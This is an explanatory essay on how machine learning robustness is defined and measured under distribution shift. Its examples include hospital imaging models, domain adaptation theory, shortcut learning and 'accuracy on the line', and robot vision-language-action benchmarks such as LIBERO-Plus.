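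Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the question "robust to what?" by comparing two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Both studies measured the AUC before and after a change. In the first, researchers tested a kidney cancer detector against six kinds of adversarial attack. In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from Shenzhen, China, and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Passing one of these tests would be little evidence that a detector could pass the other. Tamponi and colleagues conclude that the relevant changes depend on the use case, the data and the type of model, and that a system can be robust in one context but not in another.

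### An example with four hospitals

Suppose a model's accuracy is 94% at the hospital that developed it and 93%, 91% and 78% at three others. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital, and the tolerance is a loss of up to 5 percentage points from the first hospital's result. The losses at the other hospitals are 1, 3 and 16 points, so the model is robust if the domain is the first three hospitals but not if it is all four.

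The mean over the four hospitals is 89%, exactly 5 points below the baseline, so a developer who applied the tolerance to the mean would pass the model. Weighting the mean by number of patients would raise it if the fourth hospital were small. For example, if that hospital had 5% of the patients and the other three had equal shares of the rest, the mean would be about 92%.

Averages hide such failures in practice too. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) examines programs that detect fake news on the Chinese platform Weibo. One averaged 88.65% accuracy, but scored 97.37% on military topics and 75% on science. Two others averaged 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracies on their weakest topics differed by 2.7 points.

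### Stability, adaptation and resilience

Stability means that the target changes little. A system can achieve stable performance without behaving the same way everywhere. Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, describe three routes, with a self-driving car as the example:

- An invariant system does not respond to the change. The car drives in the same manner whatever the light, temperature or state of the road, which may keep its delivery times stable.
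- A responsive system adjusts its behaviour but learns nothing from doing so. The car slows down whenever snow or leaves cover the road, which may keep its safety stable.
- An adaptive system changes itself. The car learns from experience how blown dust affects its braking and uses this the next time.

Jensen and colleagues prefer an invariant system, all else being equal, because it needs no time to adjust. Responsive and adaptive systems can cope with a wider range of changes if their adjustments work. The car that never slows down also shows why we need to name the target, since its delivery times may be robust while its safety is not.

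Writers disagree on whether adaptation counts as robustness. Wang and colleagues treat it as the alternative to robustness. They define a robust design as one that is fixed in advance and tolerates uncertainty, and an adaptive design as one that collects new information to reduce uncertainty. In their example of driving in fog, the robust driver goes slowly however thick the fog is, while the adaptive driver measures the visibility and adjusts the fog lights. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, either driver can be robust if the target is safety.

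Resilience is the ability to limit the harm from a disturbance and to recover afterwards. Measuring it requires a record over time. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which deals with systems that manage congestion on power grids, compares the rewards of a disturbed and an undisturbed system over successive episodes. One measure is the area between the two reward curves. Others are the number of episodes the decline takes and the number the recovery takes.

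The same idea applies to hospitals. Suppose one model loses 16 points of accuracy when a new scanner arrives, and engineers fix the model two weeks later. The area is 16 × 2 = 32 point-weeks. Another model loses only 4 points, but the loss lasts a year, so the area is 4 × 52 = 208 point-weeks. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the second model counts as robust, even though its total loss is 6.5 times as large.

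Teams of learning agents can also have either robustness or resilience without the other. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes teams that recovered well from unusual starting positions but failed when noise in their observations persisted. Other teams handled constant noise but could not recover from unusual starting positions, often because they had seen few of them in training.

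### Drop, ratio and worst environment

Let a₀ be the accuracy under baseline conditions and a_e the accuracy in environment e. The simplest measure is the drop, a₀ − a_e. Another is the ratio a_e / a₀, which Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, call the robustness score. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use the same ratio for language-model agents but cap it at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better under the changed conditions. A third measure is the accuracy in the worst environment, min a_e.

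These measures can rank systems in opposite orders. In the table, system A is the model from the example above, and system B is a weaker model whose accuracies at the same hospitals are 70%, 69%, 69% and 68%.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest drop | 16 points | 2 points |
| Lowest ratio to baseline | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy at the worst hospital | 78% | 68% |

System A is more accurate at its worst hospital than System B is at its best, but B looks much more robust by the drop and the ratio. A program that guessed at random between two equally common answers would have the best possible values, a drop of zero and a ratio of 1, because its accuracy would stay at chance, 50%, at every hospital.

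The ratio is also not always independent of absolute performance, although *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests programs that find objects in degraded images, recommends it on that ground. In the paper's results, the ratio was linearly related to accuracy for most of the programs. The ratio also takes no account of the level of chance. A fall from 94% to 78% and a fall from 60% to 50% both give a ratio of 0.83, but in a task with two equally common answers, the second model now does no better than chance. If accuracy falls from 98% to 96%, the ratio is 0.98 even though the number of errors has doubled.

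One remedy is to ask whether a model does better under changed conditions than its baseline accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 classifiers for the ImageNet photographs. They give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new images, but mainly, perhaps, because it was more accurate to begin with. They therefore define effective robustness as

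ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on the standard and the shifted test. The function β, which they fit to the results of ordinary models, gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a given standard accuracy. If ordinary models with 80% on the standard test reached 70% on the shifted one, the first model would have an effective robustness of 5 points.

A weak model can do well on this measure too. Taori and colleagues tested classifiers on video frames that look almost alike to people. The classifiers had been trained to resist noise designed to cause errors. On one set of videos, they were on average 6.7 percentage points more accurate than their standard accuracy predicted. Yet for one common network design, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by an average of 8.5 points compared with the same network without it. Taori and colleagues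 call this second comparison relative robustness, a name that *Robust Onion* uses for the ratio instead. They say a useful training method should improve both measures.

Measuring effective robustness also requires a reliable relation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on the shifted test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that some shifts have no such relation, and that models with higher standard accuracy sometimes do worse on the shifted test. Models trained on different data also lack a common standard test, so the paper proposes using several standard tests.

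A simpler safeguard is to set a minimum level of performance as well as a tolerance. Wang and colleagues do this in their formal definition. Let h(ξ) be the cost, for example the error rate, under conditions ξ, and let ξ₀ be the true conditions. A system is robust if

|h(ξ) − h(ξ₀)| ≤ l·ε whenever d(ξ, ξ₀) ≤ ε, and h(ξ) ≤ t for all ξ in Ξ

The first part means that conditions within a distance ε of the true ones change the cost by at most l·ε, so a smaller l means greater stability. The second part requires the cost to stay at or below a ceiling t throughout the set Ξ of possible conditions. Random guessing satisfies the first part perfectly but fails the second if t is below the cost of guessing. If the hospitals in the example required at least 85% accuracy, system B would fail at every hospital, while system A would still pass at the first three.

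A large drop can occur because the task itself has become harder. Jensen and colleagues note that some changes would make even the best possible system do worse. If the fourth hospital's X-rays were so blurred that expert radiologists also lost 15 points, nearly all of the model's 16-point loss could come from the images. Researchers can allow for this by comparing a system with a reference. The corruption error, which Ben Braiek and Khomh also describe, divides a classifier's error on damaged images by that of AlexNet, an older network, on the same images. Taori and colleagues chose test sets with carefully checked labels, and cite evidence that people do about equally well on the original ImageNet test and on one of its replications. Harder images alone are therefore unlikely to explain the models' drop on that replication.

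### Worst case over a set of distributions

The worst-environment measure covers only places that somebody has tested. A more general measure is the worst-case risk, the highest expected loss over a set 𝒬 of distributions:

R_worst(f) = max R_Q(f), for Q in 𝒬

If 𝒬 contains only the four hospitals and the loss is the error rate, the worst-case risk of system A is 22%, its error at the fourth hospital. Adding every possible mixture of their patients does not change this risk, because the error on a mixture is an average of the four errors and cannot exceed the largest. To cover new kinds of hospital, 𝒬 has to contain distributions that nobody has observed, such as all those within distance ε of the training distribution. Nobody can test all of these, so researchers calculate the maximum risk or a bound on it.

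The result depends heavily on ε and the distance measure. The set may be too small to include the hospital where the system will operate, or so large that it includes changes that never happen. Wang and colleagues describe how designers can choose the system with the lowest worst-case risk, and they warn that this can reduce performance under normal conditions.

Measures based on the worst environment are also sensitive to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% at each of 20 hospitals, and each hospital tests it on 100 patients. The results will vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the lowest of the 20 will be about 84% on average. If a drop of more than 5 points counts as failure, the model will usually seem to fail at one or more hospitals even though it is equally accurate at all of them. The worst result therefore needs a confidence interval that accounts for the number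 of environments compared.

### Is robustness a concept of its own?

Robustness differs from the older concept of generalisation, a model's ability to do well on new examples from the training distribution. Freiesleben and Grote call generalisation necessary for robustness but not sufficient, because the distribution can change. By their own formula, however, it is not strictly necessary, since random guessing performs poorly but is perfectly stable. Their more careful statement, that analysing robustness is only worthwhile once a model generalises reasonably well, is easier to defend.

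Out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on data distributed differently from the training data, is a concept closer to robustness. Freiesleben and Grote object that the term leaves open which distributions count and how much loss of performance is acceptable. But one could specify both, and the two concepts would then differ little when applied to performance in new environments. Freiesleben and Grote's stronger argument is that robustness can also apply to predictions and explanations, whereas out-of-distribution generalisation concerns only performance.

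Robustness differs from uncertainty in that it treats every scenario in the domain alike, rather than weighting each by its probability. Suppose system A has a 1% chance of being used at the fourth hospital and is otherwise equally likely to be used at any of the first three. Its expected accuracy is about 92.5%, with little uncertainty, but it is still not robust over the four hospitals. Probabilities are useful when they can be estimated, but this is often impossible for future environments, which is one reason to specify a domain instead.

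Freiesleben and Grote also treat robustness as a yes-or-no property, unlike uncertainty, which comes in degrees. Jensen and colleagues instead treat robustness as a matter of degree. The two views are compatible, because one can report the smallest tolerance at which a system counts as robust. For system A, this tolerance is 3 points over the first three hospitals and 16 over all four.

Another objection is that systems will become robust on their own as they become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues answer that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that below it two agents with equal scores can react very differently to small changes. They concede more than they need to, since even a perfect score on one distribution does not guarantee good performance on another. But there is some evidence for the objection. Among the ordinary ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues studied, standard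 accuracy explained almost all the variation in accuracy on a newly collected version of the test. For those models and that shift, a separate measure of robustness would have added little to a ranking by accuracy, though it would have shown that all of them did worse on the new test.

### When a feature matters only in some contexts

Making a model avoid shortcuts by using only features that do not depend on the environment can fail when a feature is useful only in some situations. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should usually ignore the speed of the car in the next lane because that car may be running a red light or slowing down to turn. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other car may be braking for somebody the self-driving car cannot see. Either always using or always ignoring the other car's speed would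 therefore be dangerous.

Ghosal and colleagues call the ability to perform well in all such situations contextual reliability. Earlier work often measured the worst expected loss over subpopulations k, such as normal traffic and traffic slowed by an accident. They take the worst over every combination of subpopulation and context c:

max E[loss(f(X), Y)] under P_{k,c}, over all k and c

Here P_{k,c} is the distribution of subpopulation k in context c. This measure requires stable performance but allows a model to use different features in different contexts, as the best model may have to.

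Ghosal and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the background usually but not always matches the kind of bird. They blurred and cropped the bird in 5% of the pictures, which made the background useful evidence there. Ordinary training reached 67% accuracy in the worst group. A standard robust method, which minimises the loss in the worst group but had no information about the blurring, reached only 60%, probably because it had learned to ignore the background. When the definition of the groups included the blurring, the same method reached 73%.

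Their own method first trains a model to predict which features matter for a given input, then a second model to use only those features. It reached 72.8% with such information for 10% of the training pictures. On real driving data from the company Waymo, where people had marked which other road users mattered, it reduced the error in predicting a car's path from 0.817 to 0.774 when the researchers removed the irrelevant road users from the test scenes. Both experiments relied on people to identify the useful features, and Ghosal and colleagues did not address contexts missing from the training data.

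## Why can a system pass its tests and fail in a new environment?

The simplest reason is that a system meets the same kinds of cases in use as in its test, but in different proportions. Suppose a program looks for pedestrians in pictures from street cameras, and is wrong on 2% of daytime pictures and 20% of night pictures. If 5% of the test pictures come from the night, the test error is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

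In a city where half of the pictures come from the night, the error is

0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 20% = 11%

The program is no worse at either kind of picture than it was in the test. The test result was correct, but only for a mixture with few night pictures.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, treat the data as a mixture of environments d, each with a share q_d. If the error rate in environment d is R_d, the overall error is

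R = Σ_d q_d R_d

When only the shares change, the error changes by the sum over d of (new share − old share) × R_d. In the example, it rises by 0.45 × (20 − 2) = 8.1 percentage points. If the program had equal error rates by day and by night, its overall error would not change.

### Importance weighting

A developer who knows how the mixture will change can still get the right answer from the old test. As before, P is the distribution of the test data and Q that of the data in use. Write the expected loss under Q as a sum over all possible cases, then multiply and divide by P:

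R_Q(f) = Σ Q(x,y) loss(f(x),y) = Σ P(x,y) · [Q(x,y) / P(x,y)] · loss(f(x),y)

The last expression is an average over the test distribution in which each case counts Q(x,y)/P(x,y) times. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

In a test of 1,000 pictures, the 950 daytime pictures produce 19 errors and the 50 night pictures produce 10. Each daytime picture gets a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and each night picture a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10. The weighted errors add up to 10 + 100 = 110, or 11% of 1,000. The developer needs to know the share of the city's pictures taken at night, here 50%, but needs no labelled pictures from the city. The weighted result is less precise because it depends mostly on 50 pictures. Its standard error is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the unweighted result.

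Importance weighting can correct for the wrong proportion of night pictures in the test, but it fails if there are none. P(x,y) is then zero for every night picture, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Weighting the daytime pictures differently gives no information about the error at night, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the error in the city could be anything from 1% to 51%. The same problem arises when developers weight training examples.

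### A bound on the error elsewhere

A more general result covers cases where nobody knows the weights. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit on a classifier's error in a new environment. Call the environment that supplied the training data the source S and the environment of use the target T. Let H be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, each of which gives one of two answers. For every classifier h in H,

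ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The term ε_S(h) is the source error, which an ordinary test estimates.

The distance d(S,T) depends on how often pairs of classifiers disagree:

d(S,T) = 2 max |Pr_S[g(x) ≠ g′(x)] − Pr_T[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]|, over all g and g′ in H

The distance between two environments is large if two classifiers in H disagree much more often in one than in the other. Differences between the environments that no classifier in H can respond to do not count. Researchers can estimate the distance from unlabelled data, because checking whether two classifiers disagree does not require the correct answer. In practice, they train a classifier to tell source examples from target examples, and the more accurate it is, the larger the estimated distance. The full bound also includes a term for the error in estimating the distance from a limited sample.

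The last term is the combined error of the best joint predictor, the single classifier in H that does best in the two environments together:

λ = min [ε_S(g) + ε_T(g)], over all g in H

If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both places, so training on the source cannot be expected to find one.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the best joint predictor.

1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Its error is therefore at most ε_T(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target.
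2. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most ½ d(S,T) higher than their rate of disagreement in the source.
3. In the source, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

The bound is often too loose to forecast the error. In the camera example, the test mixture is the source and the city is the target. If H contains two classifiers that agree on every daytime picture and disagree on every night picture, half the distance is 0.45. If the best joint predictor is wrong on 2% of daytime and 10% of night pictures, λ is 2.4% + 6% = 8.4%. The bound is then 2.9% + 45% + 8.4% = 56.3%, although the true error is 11%. For the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, the bound would rule out no error rate, because networks could tell the hospital systems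 apart almost perfectly, which makes half the distance close to 1.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Calculating λ requires labels from the target, because λ includes the error ε_T(g). As in the earlier example of cats relabelled as dogs, the unlabelled pictures are the same whether or not every correct answer has been reversed, so a method without target labels must produce the same classifier in both cases. The classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so no such method can guarantee an error below 50% in both.

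*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that such extreme failures remain possible even under covariate shift, where the same input has the same correct answer everywhere, and with a small distance between the environments. In its counterexample, source and target points alternate along a line, and the correct answer is 0 for every source point and 1 for every target point. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both environments. The classifiers in H answer 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. With 1,000 points in each environment, the distance is only 0.002, yet any classifier in H that is perfect on the source is wrong on at least 99.9% of the target.

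Real data have a similar gap because two photographs are almost never identical. A developer can therefore infer little about new photographs from the assumption that identical inputs have identical answers. The developer usually needs the stronger assumption that similar inputs have similar answers, for a suitable meaning of "similar".

Assuming covariate shift and a small λ is not enough either. A classifier that does well in both environments may exist, but it may be impossible to identify from the source data. Ben-David and colleagues also describe pairs of tasks that a learner cannot tell apart without target labels, even though reweighting the training examples helps greatly in one and does great damage in the other. If the distance and λ are both small, the bound guarantees that a classifier with low source error also has low target error. But the developer has to assume that λ is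 small.

Methods that try to reduce the distance can increase λ. Some train a network to represent source and target images similarly, for example by removing whatever distinguishes day from night. This can match pictures with the same background instead of pictures of the same animal. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared such methods on data with shortcuts and few unlabelled target examples. Most did poorly on the target data, and some did worse than ordinary training.

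No method works for every shift. Each method that succeeds on some shifts relies on labels from the target environment or on an assumption about what stays the same, and that assumption may be false in the next environment.

### Concept shift in tables

P(Y|X) is more likely to stay the same for photographs than for tables. People who label a photograph look at the same image the model receives and mostly agree on what it shows. A table, such as a bank's records or a census, contains only the columns somebody chose to collect, and the answer may depend on much else. If it depends on a missing variable that differs between places, like fever in the earlier lung shadow example, then concept shift occurs. Liu, Wang and colleagues concluded in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023) that this kind of concept shift dominates in tabular data.

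Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with American census data in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. One task was to predict from nine features whether a working adult earns at least $50,000 a year. People of the same age, education and occupation can earn different wages in different states. For three such tasks, the researchers trained models on one state and tested them on another, using 7,650 pairs of training and test states in total.

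One study turned each row of its table into sentences, used a language model to convert these into numbers, and trained a small network on the result. The hope was that the language model's general knowledge would make up for some of the missing variables. This alone helped inconsistently. Further training on just 32 labelled people from the target state helped more, especially where concept shift was strong. In predicting who has public health insurance, the average gain was 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 state pairs and 5.4 points over the worst 500. This fits the theory, since labels from the target state carry information about P(Y|X) there that unlabelled data cannot.

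Gardner and colleagues found a different pattern when they tested 19 methods on 15 tabular tasks, including loan repayment, hospital readmission and voting. The loss of accuracy in the new environment was correlated with how much the frequency of each answer changed (0.71), but not clearly with their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. An exploratory analysis suggested that covariate shift might explain more of the remaining loss than concept shift did.

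The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues measured any change in P(Y), including changes caused by concept shift. In the lung example, the X-rays look the same in both places, but fewer of the patients with the shadow have pneumonia in the clinic than on the ward. The two teams also studied different shifts. Zeng and colleagues compared states, while many of Gardner and colleagues' tasks compare groups that differ in, for example, disability, insurance or credit risk. The claim that concept shift dominates in tables is therefore better read as a finding about particular datasets than as a law. Developers of tabular models still have a reason to ask which missing variables might differ where the model is used.

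### Underspecification

Even when one model would do well in both environments, the test may not distinguish it from models that would fail in the new one. Suppose every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that recognises the animals and one that recognises the ground both get a perfect score on the training data and any random test split. But given a photograph of a cow on a beach, the first answers "cow" and the second answers "camel". D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem underspecification. Many models can do equally well on the training data and the test, and which one training produces may depend on details as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start.

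In the earlier example of the two scanners, the shortcut was right more often than the tissue feature, so training favored it. But here the two rules are equally accurate on the data collected, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. That requires a stress test, which is a test under deliberately changed conditions, such as photographs of cows on sand.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks to detect tumours in Camelyon17, a set of breast-cancer tissue images from several hospitals. They tested the networks on new images from the same hospitals as the training data and on images from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Among models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread persisted when they averaged the results for each type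 of model over ten training runs, so the random start of training was not the only cause. Training on strongly altered copies of the images reduced the spread but did not remove it.

A stress test also needs enough examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined methods for correcting shortcuts when examples that contradict the shortcut are rare. Models scored much higher on the validation set used to choose between them than on the final test, and for one set of celebrity photographs the validation scores led to the choice of an inferior model. If the validation set has only two contradicting examples, a model that is right on half of such cases has a one in four chance of getting both right. If a developer compares 20 such models and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is over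 99%.

### Does better test accuracy help elsewhere?

Theory allows models with equal test scores to behave very differently in a new environment. In practice, they often behave much alike. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the original distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. For many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a line. They first converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The relation is then

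Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + b

with the same a and b for all the models. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) to a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to a newly collected version | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
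| Wildlife cameras to new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line relating test accuracy to accuracy in the new environment. In most cases, all the models were less accurate in the new environment, but those that scored higher on the test reliably scored higher there too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". It gave some support to the view that ordinary progress on standard tests would also improve performance under distribution shift.

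In the 2021 results, the trend was weak or absent for Camelyon17, for some artificial changes such as random noise in the pictures, and for another way of splitting the wildlife data. Gardner and colleagues later reported a correlation of 0.81 for tabular data, but they calculated it across tasks as well as models. Some tasks are easier than others in every environment, which by itself produces a positive correlation. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that the better of two models for one task will stay better in a new environment.

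Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the trend reflects the benchmarks more than the models. If shortcuts still work in a benchmark's new environment, models that use them keep their advantage, and the benchmark cannot reveal the problem it is supposed to measure. The researchers derived conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on shortcuts, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed the trend. An earlier paper by three of them, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition of this type: the correlation between the shortcut and the answer must reverse or become weak enough in the new environment.

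We can work out how weak is enough in a simple case. Suppose an object's shape gives the right answer 85% of the time in every environment, while its colour gives the right answer 98% of the time in the training environment. One model uses only shape, another uses only colour, and a third uses colour for a random half of the pictures and shape for the rest.

| Where tested | Shape only | Half and half | Colour only |
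|---|---|---|---|
| Training environment (colour right 98%) | 85% | 91.5% | 98% |
| New environment, colour right 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 90% |
| New environment, colour right 50% | 85% | 67.5% | 50% |
| New environment, colour right 2% | 85% | 43.5% | 2% |

In the second row, colour has become a less reliable shortcut, but the models keep the same ranking and accuracy on the line still holds. The ranking reverses only when colour is right less often than shape, which is right 85% of the time. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated the extreme case, in which the colour correlation flips. As colour became more predictive in training, an ordinary model's accuracy rose towards 99% in training and fell to 14% in the new environment. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% in both environments.

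Like shortcuts, noisy data together with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy in a new environment negative, according to *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*. The correlation also depends on which models are compared. If the models in the table differed mainly in how well they had learned shape, those that had learned it better would tend to be more accurate in every environment.

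### What an average can hide

A positive correlation between models' accuracy in the original and new environments may also hide a negative one on part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such parts with a method they call OODSelect. They trained hundreds to thousands of models per dataset and recorded which examples from the new environment each model got right. An algorithm then searched those examples for a subset of a given size on which models that were more accurate in the original environment tended to be less accurate. They checked the result on models not used in the search.

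Among classifiers that separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, the correlation between test accuracy and accuracy on all 71,433 images from a new hospital system was +0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, or 77%, it was −0.60. The other 23% can reverse the overall trend if models with higher test accuracy do much better on them. Suppose model B has higher test accuracy than model A. On the larger part of the new data, B is right 68% of the time and A 70%. On the rest, B is right 80% of the time and A 60%. Overall, B is right 70.8% of the time and A 67.7%, even though B is less accurate on most of the images.

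These subsets made up about half of a collection of online comments and 40% of the tissue images from one hospital, but only 6% of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. In one version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of aggregation. The conference version uses "can be", which fits this range of results better.

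Several checks provide evidence against the objection that a search through thousands of images will always find some on which the better models do worse. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the search had not simply picked out hard or mislabelled cases. The negative correlation on the images selected by the search also persisted, with a different strength, when the search and the check used entirely different kinds of network.

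However, these checks used new models on the same images, so they do not establish that the pattern would recur in new patients. The cause is also uncertain. The X-ray subset contained more patients with one group of disorders of the lung's lining (68%, compared with 61% overall), and it also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are too small for a hospital to tell which of its patients are affected. The negative correlation is good evidence that the average hid a different pattern in this subset, but weaker evidence that a shortcut caused it.

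Both sides of the dispute are right, but about different questions. Someone choosing between models for their average accuracy can usually rely on the better test score if the new data were collected in a similar way, as with the repeated versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy on the line can hold even when models use shortcuts, provided the shortcuts remain more reliable than the features they displace. Salaudeen and colleagues are right that a benchmark where it holds cannot measure reliance on shortcuts, and that test scores can mislead when a shortcut weakens enough or when performance on a particular group matters more than the average. Their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line suits researchers who study shortcuts. A hospital would do better to choose test data that resemble its own patients, whether or not those data show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's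 *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), which summarizes this research, similarly recommends against selecting models with evaluations that do not reflect the intended use.

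## How much performance do vision, robot and tabular systems lose when conditions change?

The size of the loss depends on what changes. Many early tests used artificial changes, such as blur added to photographs. In 2020, Koh and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera sites and later years. Miller and colleagues took their tumour slides, wildlife photographs and satellite images from WILDS. Benchmarks for tabular and traffic data have since used real shifts too, while robot researchers mostly change one condition at a time in simulation.

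### Seven changes to a robot's surroundings

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction as input and produce movements. A standard test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Several models succeed in more than 95% of attempts, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, therefore changed seven conditions separately:

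- Camera: the position, angle and field of view of the camera that films the arm from outside.
- Starting pose: the position of the arm when the task begins.
- Language: the wording of the instruction.
- Light: its brightness, direction and colour, and the shadows.
- Background: the materials of the table and the room.
- Noise: blur and other disturbances in the images.
- Layout: extra objects on the table, or a new place for the target object.

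Ten published robot models, four of them versions of OpenVLA, had an average success rate of 90.6% in the original setting. The average fell to 28.5% with changed cameras and 30.5% with changed starting poses. Reworded instructions and new backgrounds caused smaller drops, to 65.3% and 67.5%.

A new background doesn't change the correct movement. Moving the camera is a concept shift, at least for a model that relies on where an object appears in the picture, because the same spot in the picture now corresponds to a different place on the table and so requires a different movement.

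A second camera on the robot's wrist greatly reduces the performance lost when the outside camera moves. On the standard test, OpenVLA-OFT scored nearly the same with a wrist camera (97.1%) as without one (95.3%). When the outside camera moved, the scores fell to 59.7% and 16.8%. The wrist camera is also why some models cope well with changed light. When Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's images with black frames, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

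Some of the small losses are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem. Rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.6 points. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction, its success rate hardly changed on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task. Its stability under rewording therefore came partly from the instruction having little effect on its behavior. The instruction must have had some effect, since rewording it lowered success and leaving it out hurt performance on the longest tasks.

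The results for changes in layout follow a similar pattern. Five of the ten models lost little when the researchers added objects, but success dropped sharply when they moved the target. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark built on the same tasks, models made the usual grasping movement even when the target object was missing. This suggests that they had learned where the target usually was rather than how to recognise it, though according to the paper such examples do not prove it.

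### What newer robot models gained

*ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model of the same name that also learns to predict the video of what happens next, with extra weight in training on the aspects that depend on the robot's own movements. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) built w²VLA, which handles where the object is and which skill to perform in separate steps. The table compares both models' success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in per cent, with those of the ten 2025 models and π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence.

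| Change | Average of the ten | Best of the ten | π0.5 | ΔWAM | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 88.6 |
| Camera | 28.5 | 66.4 | 75.4 | 60.9 | 9.8 |
| Starting pose | 30.5 | 50.3 | 77.5 | 96.2 | 59.9 |
| Language | 65.3 | 83.6 | 85.6 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
| Light | 61.0 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 86.8 | 87.0 |
| Background | 67.5 | 92.5 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 87.5 |
| Noise | 50.8 | 79.4 | 89.7 | 96.4 | 88.1 |
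| Layout | 60.9 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 58.4 | 67.3 |

ΔWAM loses 2 points when the starting pose changes but 37 when the camera does. w²VLA loses nothing when instructions are reworded, because another program first translates each instruction into a fixed command naming a skill and an object. But it almost always fails when the camera is moved. Tsagkas and colleagues explain that it learned to link the object's position in the image to an arm movement, which works only for the camera position used in training. They also gave it object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would not have, so its other scores may be too high.

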